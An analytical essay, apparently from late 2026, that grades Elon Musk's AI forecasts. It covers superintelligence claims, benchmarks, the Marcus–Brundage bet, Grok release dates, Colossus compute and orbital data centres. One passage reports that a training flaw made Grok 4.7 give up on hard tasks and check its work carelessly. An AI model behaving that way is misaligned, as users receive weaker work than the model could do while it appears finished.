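On 1 December 2026 Musk said on a podcast that superintelligence can certainly hold more advanced conversations than all humans put together, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*. He made the claim in the present tense, and nobody has a way to measure this ability for humanity as a whole.

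### Three readings of "smarter than any human"

The forecast about a single human has three reasonable readings:

- **Tests:** AI scores higher than the best human on many tests of intellectual ability.
- **Expert work:** AI does most kinds of cognitive work better than a typical expert in each.
- **Everything:** AI beats every human at every cognitive task.

Musk's claim that AI will be smarter than any human is easiest to meet if "smarter" means better at tests, because tests are short and have answers that someone can mark. Being better at expert work is closest to what an employer would care about, and it includes long projects, vague instructions and tasks for which nobody has written a test. If "smarter" means better at everything, a single counterexample would disprove the claim, such as one novelist who still writes better than any AI.

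Musk's 2024 wording, "smarter than any one human", could fit any of the three readings. People call someone the smartest person in a room without meaning that he is the best at everything. Musk's later definitions are stricter. "Smarter than any human at anything" matches the everything reading almost word for word, and the forecast of August 2026 limits that reading to work on a computer.

### The end of 2025

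Taylor graded Musk's 2024 forecast "mostly false" but added that it was hard to evaluate because AI's capabilities are "jagged", meaning that a system may do very well on some hard tasks and fail some easy ones.

If being smarter means doing better on tests, Musk was partly right. *Boys Who Cried AI*, despite its verdict on his 2020 forecast, accepts that by 2025 leading systems beat humans on many narrow benchmarks. They were not yet the best at mathematics. Alberto, in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, describes AI at the end of 2025 as better than students but worse than professors. It could reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but dozens of teenagers do that every year.

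If the claim is about doing expert work, he was clearly wrong. Marcus reports in *Promises are cheap* that the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid online work AI can complete, stood at 2.5% in December 2025. Typical experts routinely complete entire jobs, so an AI that does the work better must be able to do so too. That is a high standard, and AI was useful for parts of many more jobs.

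Measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, support the same conclusion. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025, succeeded in only half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to a fifth.

Musk's forecast also failed if it meant that AI would be smarter than any human at everything. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and ordinary people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. It seems very unlikely that any model did much better three months earlier. On this reading, the "within two years" version of the forecast, which expired that April, failed too.

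### The end of 2026

The next deadline is 31 December 2026, a few weeks away. AI has improved so much since the last deadline that people no longer all agree on whether it is smarter than any human.

If "smarter" is measured by tests, Musk has already been proved right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems on which the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Understanding AI (2026) reported in a July headline that an OpenAI model had "crushed" top human programmers at a world coding competition, but added that programmers were not yet obsolete.

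On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its notes. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, but the higher one is still an AI achievement, and Musk's forecast did not require AI to work without such help.

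If the tests reading came true in early September 2026, the April 2024 forecast took about 29 months and Musk had allowed just under 21:

$$\text{slip ratio} = \frac{28.9}{20.8} \approx 1.4$$

This is far better than his 4.0 for robotaxis without a monitor, but it relies on the reading most favourable to him and a date that others could reasonably dispute.

The most striking result is November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge developed with Claude. Two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean certified it a day after its release, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal proof is about 17 million lines long, and James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, noted that no human yet fully understands it.

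Alpöge had found a way around an obstacle in an older method, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude did mathematics that he could not yet follow. This can reasonably be called superhuman mathematics, but it is weaker evidence for Musk's conclusion that general superintelligence had arrived.

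The inference depends on whether other fields are like mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. Programming has a similar but partial check, because a computer can run the code. Much of the work in law, management or history has no such check, so an AI that practises on its own may get better at sounding right rather than being right. But AI advanced in mathematics faster than mathematicians expected, which is some reason to doubt confident claims that it won't surpass people in other fields.

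The best evidence on expert work suggests that AI does not yet match human experts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.8, which the agents mainly used. METR estimated in May that another Claude model had an even chance of completing tasks of at least 16 hours, though METR's tests could not reliably measure anything longer.

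A typical expert probably still outperforms an AI working alone at most cognitive work. Someone who values speed and breadth more could disagree, since no human expert works in every field. Without a fixed list of occupations and a standard for each, the question will still be open at the end of December.

If "smarter than any human" means better at everything, Musk's prediction will almost certainly prove wrong. In October, Zvi still listed writing in *AI #190* among the things that language models do not do well. Self-driving, an example Yann LeCun has used, may be another counterexample. El Cronista reported that LeCun also said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

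Driving is mostly a cognitive task, because the car supplies the strength and the driver supplies only perception and judgement. LeCun's example counts against the January 2026 forecast, which had no exceptions. It counts less against the August forecast, because Musk could argue that moving a car is "shaping atoms".

Musk's own statements do not suggest that he thinks AI has surpassed humans at everything. In late November he wrote that AI and robots would eventually surpass humans in all types of activity, according to the Azerbaijani outlet 1News. That is compatible with his post about superintelligence if he meant that AI had already surpassed humans at intellectual work and only physical work remained. But in September he did not expect AI to surpass humans in all fields until the end of 2027.

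| Reading | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best human on many tests | Partly met | Met |
| Better than a typical expert at most cognitive work | Missed | Open, probably a miss |
| Better than every human at every cognitive task | Missed | Open, almost certainly a miss |

### Nearer than the cautious forecasters?

A forecaster can be wrong and still be closer to the truth than people who gave later dates. The clearest example is in mathematics. In 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt accepted a bet from Tamay Besiroglu, who said that AI would produce number theory papers good enough for a leading journal within five years. Litt gave him 3:1 odds, which suggests that Litt thought the chance was no more than about one in four.

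Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* recounts that Litt had conceded by August 2026. The discussion that led to the bet began in March 2025, so AI needed at most 17 of the 60 months. The slip ratio is therefore below 0.3, and AI arrived more than three times as fast as Litt had expected. Musk's ratio of 1.4 is a smaller error, but Litt agreed to a definite test and admitted that he had lost.

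Other optimists made much the same mistake about 2025 as Musk. Taylor lists Aidan McLaughlin, under his online name Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did. Another company's model proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than eleven months after his deadline. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that Taylor graded were too optimistic, but she warns that people who make near-term predictions are more likely to expect fast progress.

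For the stricter readings, nobody can yet say who was nearer, because the event hasn't happened. But it is possible to work out what would have to happen. If Musk gave the date $t_M$ and a more cautious forecaster gave the date $t_C$, Musk will have been nearer if the event comes before the midpoint:

$$t^{*} = \frac{t_M + t_C}{2}$$

| Forecaster | Date given | Musk's date at about that time | Musk was nearer if it happens before |
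|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2023 | AGI by 2028, even odds | End of 2025 | Mid-2027 |
| Eli Lifland, 2025 | Superintelligence in July 2034 | End of 2026 | October 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy, 2025 | AGI in about a decade | End of 2026 | Early 2031 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI in October 2032 | End of 2026 | End of 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI in 2050 | End of 2026 | 2038 |

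Legg co-founded DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Karpathy co-founded OpenAI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and his date comes from a model in which he set every parameter to his own median estimate. The institute's figure, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is the median for those who assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI requires AI to beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

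These definitions differ, so the midpoints are rough, but the answer still depends on who counts as cautious. Musk could easily prove closer than the institute's median expert, since AI would have until 2038 to reach the milestone. It would be much harder for his 2024 forecast to prove closer than Legg's, which Legg had held for years, because AI would have to reach AGI by the middle of 2027.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the cautious forecasters. Someone who gives even odds by 2028 sees a 50% chance that the event comes later, while Musk usually gives one date and a word such as "probably". His forecast for the end of 2025 was wrong on the two stricter readings, regardless of who turns out to be closer. If AGI arrives in 2029, Musk will have been closer than the median expert but wrong every time he named an earlier year.

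Musk's current dates are less unusual than his old ones. Taylor quotes Anthropic's 2025 expectation that systems matching Nobel winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. She also quotes Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, as expecting something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing sceptic of generative AI, has repeatedly asked Musk to bet on his forecasts. After Musk gave 2029 as his forecast in May 2022, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in an open letter, which VentureBeat covered at the time. Within days, Marcus and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa raised the offer to $500,000.

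In April 2024 Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Damion Hankejh, an investor, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus offered another $1 million bet after Musk's August 2026 post. He says Musk answered neither of his offers.

Marcus would almost certainly have won the 2024 bet under any terms he was likely to accept. The 2022 bet would still be open, and the advances of 2026 have made Musk's side more attractive. Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believed. When he said "probably", he implied a chance above 50%, so an even-money bet should have appealed to him, but $1 million is trivial to a man of his wealth and losing would have brought bad publicity. Because he did not respond, the two men never agreed on a written resolution criterion, which a bet would have required.

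In his September 2026 post *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus complains that journalists repeat such forecasts without checking Musk's record. He also argues that AI is still far from the forecast of superhuman ability at everything digital. As evidence, he cites ten tasks that he and Brundage agreed on at the end of 2024, and says AI had still solved "approximately zero" of them.

The tasks come from a bet between the two men. Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that a panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Brundage will donate $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if it can, so Brundage needed to be at least 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early group of 54 forecasters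 gave him a 17% chance of winning.

| Task | Has AI done it by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Follow an unseen film and know when to laugh | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Probably |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unclear |
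| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Arguably, in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Probably |

The panel has not ruled on any task, so these judgements rest on indirect evidence. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task by the end of 2025. Film is harder because it also requires vision, and Understanding AI wrote in June 2026 that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models were very good at understanding images. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video game task, but its games are much simpler than commercial ones.

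Early in 2026 Marcus cited some evidence on legal briefs, a database of 914 cases in which lawyers got into trouble over AI errors, up from 112 less than a year before. But the number grows when more lawyers use AI, and it reflects careless use of ordinary products, while the bet is about whether any system can do the job reliably. The programming task is a severe test because even experienced human teams seldom write 10,000 lines without a bug.

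Marcus's figure of "approximately zero" was already too low for mathematics when he wrote it, because in May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. According to Alberto, this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield. Zvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Astra then solved ten more open problems for roughly $2,000 in computing and translated each of its arguments into Lean.

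Marcus could answer that the bet requires paradigm-shifting discoveries, that the Riemann proof confirms what most mathematicians already believed, and that Alpöge chose the approach. The proof-translation task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and translating the model's own arguments is probably easier than translating other people's. These are fair objections to awarding Brundage the points now, but the results are still substantial progress toward meeting the bet's terms.

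Brundage can still lose easily. He loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, and it may fail the two that involve writing books and screenplays, in which case it must do all the other eight. A single failure would make Musk's forecast for the same date wrong, because that forecast covers digital work that doesn't require shaping atoms, which includes writing a novel.

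## Forecasts about Grok, scientific discovery and computing capacity

Musk runs xAI and decides when it releases its Grok models and how many chips it buys. He has no such control over when other laboratories make progress, so one would expect his forecasts about xAI to be among his most accurate.

### Release dates

In July 2024 Musk said Grok 3 would come at the end of that year. xAI released it on 17 February 2025, about seven weeks late, which gives a slip ratio of 1.3.

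Musk's forecast for Grok 4 looks more accurate. In late June 2025 he said it would come out just after 4 July, and xAI launched it on 9 July. But at the end of April he had told subscribers to expect an early version of Grok 3.5 the following week, and xAI never released a model under that name. If Grok 3.5 became Grok 4, it was about two months late.

He has done much worse with Grok 5. In September 2025 it was due by the end of that year, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025). In June 2026 xAI was still training it, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, told investors. On 10 November Musk wrote that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5", a model from the rival laboratory Anthropic, within "2 or 3 months" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*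 (2026)). By then 419 days had passed since a forecast that allowed 105, so the slip ratio was already 4.0. If "2 or 3 months" means late January 2027, the slip rate is

$$\text{slip rate} = \frac{2027.07 - 2026.0}{2026.86 - 2025.71} \approx 0.9$$

That is about as bad as his record on unsupervised driving.

These dates are a little hard to judge because xAI decides what to call each model. It could have used the name Grok 5 for the much larger model it began testing in June 2026, which would have made Musk's record look better. It called that model Grok 4.5, so Musk seems to be reserving the name Grok 5 for a bigger advance.

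Even his forecasts for the next few days or weeks are unreliable. He gave 12 September 2026 as the date for Grok 4.7, then said it needed a few more days. According to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), this was probably because xAI had penalised long answers too heavily during reinforcement learning, which made the model give up on hard tasks and check its work carelessly. Musk also said that Grok 4.8 would finish its initial training that week. In November that stage was complete, but xAI had rewritten the software for the next one, which Musk said "took some extra time" in a post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*.

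In June he had also said that a new model, trained from scratch, would follow every month for the rest of 2026 (IANS, *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla*, 2026). Grok 4.7 came out in September and Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 10 November, so Musk had missed the monthly schedule by October.

| Model | Forecast made | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | End of 2024 | Released 17 Feb 2025 |
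| Grok 3.5 | Late Apr 2025 | The following week | Never released under that name |
| Grok 4 | Late June 2025 | Just after 4 July | Released 9 July 2025 |
| Grok 5 | Sept 2025 | End of 2025 | Unreleased on 10 Nov 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | Sept 2026 | 12 Sept 2026 | Released later that month |

Musk's optimism is mostly about the model after next, and he is more sober about the models he already has. In September he rated Grok 4.7 as equal to Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not to the later Opus 5.1. In November he said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece.

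The November forecast is easy to check. Anthropic has published a score of 66.4% for Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. If xAI releases Grok 5 by 10 February 2027, anyone can compare its score with that figure. A fair comparison would need to run both models at similar effort levels, since the published scores for rival models used different settings.

### A 10% chance of AGI

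On 18 October 2025 Musk put the chance that Grok 5 would reach AGI at "10% and rising". But TeslaMagz's *Elon Musk says grok 5 has a 10% chance of achieving AGI* also quotes him as saying that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". Asked in September 2026 how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he said Grok 5 would be AGI, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

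If Grok 5 turns out not to be AGI, Musk's 10% forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, while his statement that it "will be" AGI gets 0.90 if "will be" means 95%. A tally of his predictions could therefore make him look like a careful forecaster or a reckless one, depending on which statement it includes.

The words "and rising" are also odd. A forecaster's probability should already include the evidence he expects to see. If $E$ is some future result, such as a good test score during training, then

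$$P(\text{AGI}) = P(E)\,P(\text{AGI}\mid E) + P(\lnot E)\,P(\text{AGI}\mid \lnot E)$$

So his probability today is the average of the probabilities he might hold later. Someone who is sure he will say 20% next month should say 20% now. Musk may only have meant that his estimate had recently risen, which fits his remark a month earlier that he had never before thought xAI had a chance of reaching AGI.

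Musk has said nothing that would settle whether Grok 5 is AGI. A usable criterion would need a deadline and an outside test chosen before the release. It would also need to specify the version, because xAI could keep improving a model for years and still call it Grok 5. The phrase "indistinguishable from AGI" adds to the problem, because he could claim success whenever critics can't agree on a test that Grok 5 fails.

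Even with a good criterion, one forecast would reveal little about Musk's calibration. Grok 5 would have a 90% chance of falling short if its true chance of success was 10%, and a 99% chance if it was 1%. Failure is only 1.1 times as likely in the second case, so it would be almost no evidence that 10% was too high.

### New technologies and new physics

At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said he expected Grok to discover useful new technologies by the end of 2026, and perhaps by the end of 2025. He thought it might discover new physics in 2026 and almost certainly would within two years (by July 2027).

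Both outer deadlines are still open in early December 2026, though the first is only weeks away. The summary of SpaceX's June prospectus says that its AI "advances scientific discovery", but it names no discovery. As evidence of Grok's scientific ability, it cites a score on GPQA Diamond, a set of questions written by experts. Answering questions to which experts know the answers is different from finding something they don't know. The omission suggests that SpaceX had no impressive example by June, but it isn't conclusive, because the company filed the prospectus seven months before the first deadline.

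Whether the technology forecast comes true depends heavily on what counts as a useful new technology. If a slightly faster piece of code that Grok wrote and xAI now uses is enough, as it arguably is, the forecast has probably come true already. Most listeners would have expected something that outsiders use and that specialists credit to Grok, and by that standard the forecast is on course to fail.

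The physics forecast may be hard to judge by its deadline, because physicists accept a new law or particle only after experiments support it, and those can take years to build. If Grok proposed a correct theory in the spring of 2027, physicists might not be able to confirm it by July. It would be fair to leave the forecast unresolved in that case, and to count it as a miss if Grok has proposed nothing that physicists think is worth testing.

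Models from companies other than xAI produced important new mathematics in 2026. Musk deserves some credit for expecting AI to make discoveries around this time, but he predicted that Grok would make them, and in technology and physics rather than mathematics.

### Colossus

Musk's best forecast about xAI concerned its computing capacity. In May 2024 he told investors that he wanted a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running by the fall of 2025, and that he would hold himself personally responsible for delivering it on time (Gardizy, in *Musk Plans xAI Supercomputer, Dubbed ‘Gigafactory of Compute’*). This was more a target and a promise than a forecast, but it had a definite size and date.

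The machine, Colossus, is in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI follows such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and the arrival of the 100,000th chip to 2 September, about a year before the deadline. Counting from the middle of May to the first day of fall 2025,

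$$\text{slip ratio} = \frac{110}{495} \approx 0.2$$

Few of his other forecasts come close to that. SpaceX says the first cluster took 122 days, which is close to the 131 days given by Epoch's dates. The target may have been too easy, since work had already begun when he announced it, and a chief executive who promises investors something in person has a reason to choose a date he can beat. But the planned machine was at least four times as large as the biggest existing clusters, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk plans xAI supercomputer, The Information reports* (2024), and few people would have called a date 16 months away cautious.

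In September 2024 Musk said Colossus would double in size within a few months. It reached 200,000 chips by 17 February 2025, five and a half months later, which is at the long end of "a few months".

The record for Colossus 2, also in Memphis, is more mixed. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster there online "even faster", in 91 days, and the second in 64, but it didn't count from the start of the project. xAI bought the warehouse on 7 March 2025, according to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* says the first cluster was online by 19 October, more than seven months later. Epoch dates the second to April 2026, 169 days after the first. Dates based on satellite images can be slightly off, but not by enough to explain these gaps. SpaceX presumably counts from a later step, such as installing the first chips, so its figures don't show that Colossus 2 was built faster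 than Colossus 1.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as a gigawatt cluster (1,000 megawatts, or MW) and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. The first claim was false at the time. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch's images showed about 350 MW of cooling, and Epoch now puts the computing equipment at 239 MW for that month. Cooling and other overheads would bring the total to roughly 335 MW, a third of what he claimed.

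SpaceX's prospectus also contradicts him. In June it reported that the two Colossus sites together provided about 1.0 gigawatt, and the two clusters it listed as complete at Colossus 2 totaled 430 megawatts.

| Date | Power of computing equipment at Colossus 2 (Epoch AI) | Musk's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2026 | 239 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Apr 2026 | 490 MW | 1,500 MW |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | |
| Nov 2026 | 946 MW | |
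| Feb 2027 | 1,531 MW (projected) | |

By June 2026, Colossus 2 was within Epoch's margin of error of one gigawatt. About 80% of Epoch's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). So Musk claimed one gigawatt about five months too early. His 1.5-gigawatt forecast had a slip ratio of at least 2.8 by November, and the ratio will be 3.9 if Epoch's projection for February holds.

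Even so, construction has been very fast. In November, Colossus 2 was the world's second-largest AI data centre, behind one in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. But anyone who planned a training run around Musk's dates would have had less than a third of the expected power in April.

### Computing in orbit

Musk now predicts that AI data centres will move into space, where solar panels get nearly constant sunlight. None of his deadlines for this has passed yet.

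| Said | Forecast | Deadline | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2026 | Space is the lowest-cost place for AI | Jan 2028, "maybe" Jan 2029 | Open |
| Feb 2026 | Space is the "most economically compelling" place for AI | Aug 2028, or Feb 2029 at the latest | Open |
| Feb 2026 | More AI launched each year than the total on Earth | Early 2031 | Open |
| June 2026 | SpaceX begins deploying AI satellites | "As early as 2028" | Open |

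The January wording comes from Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), and Fortune (2026) quotes the first of the February forecasts. The last row is SpaceX's own expectation, which makes Musk's cost forecast look very tight. If SpaceX launches its first AI satellite in January 2028, orbital computing will have at most 13 months to go from one satellite to being cheaper than any data centre on Earth. The prospectus also warns that orbital computing may never be commercially viable. Musk did not mention this when he said on a podcast that the comparison was "not even close".

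His interviewer there, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that energy is only 10 to 15% of a data centre's total cost, as R&D World recounts. Even free electricity would save at most 15%, so orbit would be cheaper only if launching the hardware and replacing chips that nobody can repair cost less than that. Musk replied that electricity output outside China is roughly flat while chip output keeps climbing. His reply concerns the availability of power rather than its price. If new data centres on Earth have to wait years for a grid connection, an expensive data centre in orbit could still be worth building. But xAI got around the problem at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines, and others can do the same until turbines or permits run short.

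Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, expect costs in space and on Earth to become equal in the late 2030s, about a decade after Musk's date, though they think orbital data centres could start to be viable sooner.

For 2031, Musk forecasts far more, "a few hundred gigawatts per year". SpaceX calculates that even 100 gigawatts a year would mean lifting about a million tonnes into orbit annually. By March 2026 it had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. Its new rocket, Starship, is supposed to carry 100 tonnes, so a million tonnes would take 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. Future versions may carry twice as much, but by June 2026 Starship had not yet delivered a payload to orbit.

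### Does he forecast construction better than research?

Judging by Colossus, Musk might be good at estimating how long it takes to build things but poor at estimating how long it takes to invent them. A plausible reason is that a data centre consists of parts that other people already make, and extra money and workers can speed up most of the steps. But a company developing a new model may not know what is wrong until training is well under way, as happened with Grok 4.7.

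The resolved cases give this idea some support. Of the three forecasts about Colossus, two came true (100,000 chips by fall 2025, and the doubling) and one failed (1.5 gigawatts by April 2026). Of the six forecasts about models, the one for Grok 4 came true, but those for Grok 3, Grok 3.5, Grok 4.7, Grok 5 and the monthly releases did not.

These numbers are too small to show much. If construction and research made no difference, and the three successes had fallen at random among the nine forecasts, the probability that at least two would be about construction is

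$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{6}{1} + \binom{3}{3}\binom{6}{0}}{\binom{9}{3}} = \frac{19}{84} \approx 0.23$$

The evidence is weaker still because the cases aren't independent. The delays to Grok 5 and to the monthly releases probably share causes. Reclassifying a single case would also change the result. Someone who thinks five and a half months is more than "a few" would count one success in three construction forecasts, against one in six model forecasts.

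The size of the errors does not cleanly separate the two groups either. The slip ratio for Grok 3 was 1.3, much better than the ratio for 1.5 gigawatts at Colossus 2. The strongest support for the idea comes from one forecast, for the first Colossus cluster, which took a fifth of the time allowed. That is good evidence that Musk can sometimes beat the date he sets for a large building project, but it is too little to conclude that his construction dates are generally reliable, especially for something like orbital computing, which requires a great deal of invention before anyone can build it at scale.

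## Why the dates are early

When Musk gets a date wrong, it is nearly always too early. The main exception is the first Colossus cluster, which took a fifth of the time he allowed. If his errors came only from the difficulty of prediction, his dates would be too late about as often as too early, so something probably biases them toward being early.

Musk's dates may be early because of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take despite knowing that similar projects ran late. If so, he believes his dates, and they should become more accurate when he compares them with past results. He might instead choose early dates to hurry his engineers, in which case he should give staff earlier dates than he gives investors. If his motive is financial, his errors should tend to help the share price. If he misjudges technology, his errors should cluster around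 open research problems, where nobody knows what steps remain.

### An experiment on the planning fallacy

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, surveyed 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for their most accurate prediction of when they would submit, as well as the dates if everything went as well or as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

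On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5, a slip ratio of 1.6. Only 11 of the 37 finished by their best-guess date, and 18 by their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the real delay was longer. Students who predicted later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions were still informative.

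These students had no share price to support and no staff to motivate, and a thesis needs no untested technology. Honest people also give early dates, so Musk's early dates are weak evidence that he is dishonest. But his slip ratios for self-driving were often 4 or more. The students were only weeks from finishing a familiar kind of work, so the study can't show whether the same bias grows that large on a project lasting years.

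In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told participants to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions. Otherwise, people tended to blame earlier delays on outside, temporary or one-off causes, which let them expect better next time. Musk gave a similar explanation in 2018, when he said Tesla had missed its coast-to-coast drive because it had been busy with the Model 3.

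The usual remedy is to take an "outside view". *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a method from Kahneman and Lovallo, in which a planner collects similar past projects, looks at how they turned out, and compares the new project with them. Musk's own forecasts would have served. By July 2023, he had said in each of the previous four years that unsupervised driving would arrive that year, and he had been wrong each time. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude formula for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

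$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{0+1}{4+2} \approx 17\%$$

Musk said "I think" it would happen that year, which implies a probability above 50%. He could have had good technical reasons to go above 17%, but they would have had to be better than his reasons in the four earlier years.

### What Musk admits

Musk knows that his dates tend to be early. In July 2023 he said he had been wrong before, and in October 2024 he called himself "a little optimistic with time frames". Buehler and colleagues describe this pattern, in which people are fairly pessimistic about their predictions in general but optimistic about the one they are making now.

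These admissions are consistent with sincere optimism, but they are also useful in court. In January 2021, the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Musk's 2017 statements that Tesla would be able to make 5,000 cars a week. According to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, the decision confirmed that US law can protect such goals if they come with meaningful warnings. A careful executive would therefore mention his optimism whether or not he believed the date.

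Musk's admissions that he is optimistic are also hard to reconcile with his 2024 remark that he aims for dates he has an even chance of meeting. Someone who knows he is optimistic can correct for it by adding time until half of his forecasts come true. Musk's later dates show no consistent correction. Driverless rides in Texas began only three weeks later than he forecast, but nine months after making that forecast, he said that Tesla would probably serve half the US population within six months.

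### What staff, investors and regulators heard

Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in a video the company filed with regulators that Musk "actually is motivated by audacious goals" (Tesla). Comparing what he told employees with what he told investors at the same time would test whether his public dates are really goals for his staff, but little of that evidence is public.

The best example is Optimus. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla's internal plan called for roughly 10,000 robots that year, but that he expected several thousand. The motivational explanation accounts for why staff were given a higher number than investors, but it can't explain why the number given to investors was also far too high.

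Before Musk gave investors the 2017 production goal of 5,000 cars a week, factory staff had suggested to him that it was unreasonable. Davis Polk notes that such disagreement does not on its own establish an intent to deceive. Musk may have thought his staff were wrong, but a lack of warning can't explain the error.

Tesla was more cautious with regulators than Musk was with investors. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that Teslas would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. When Tesla wrote to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020 and March 2021, it was equivocal about whether it could reach full autonomy by the end of the year, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). This is the best evidence that the audience affected the message, but it isn't conclusive.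 The company's view may have differed from Musk's, and its statements to the DMV concerned only one feature, for driving on city streets. Tesla also had a reason to sound modest, since California regulates autonomous vehicles more strictly than driver assistance.

### How extrapolation can always give "next year"

Tesla also told the DMV that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". That method can produce the same forecast every year, even from someone who is sincere. Suppose the share of trips on which the car makes a serious mistake, $f_t$, halves each year. Last year's improvement then equals everything that remains:

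$$f_{t-1} - f_t = 2f_t - f_t = f_t$$

If the share fell from 10% to 5% this year, another five-point fall would bring it to zero, so someone who expects the same gain again will predict success next year. If the share then falls to 2.5% next year, another fall of 2.5 points would bring it to zero, so he will again predict success a year away. His predicted date moves back one year each year, a slip rate of 1, which was Musk's rate between July 2020 and July 2023.

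The halving is only an assumption, but it shows how a technical misjudgement and the planning fallacy could work together. The forecaster extrapolates wrongly and arrives at a date that is too early, then treats each year as a new case and so doesn't notice that the same calculation failed last time.

It's harder to show that his errors are concentrated in research, since his record at xAI offers only weak support for that idea.

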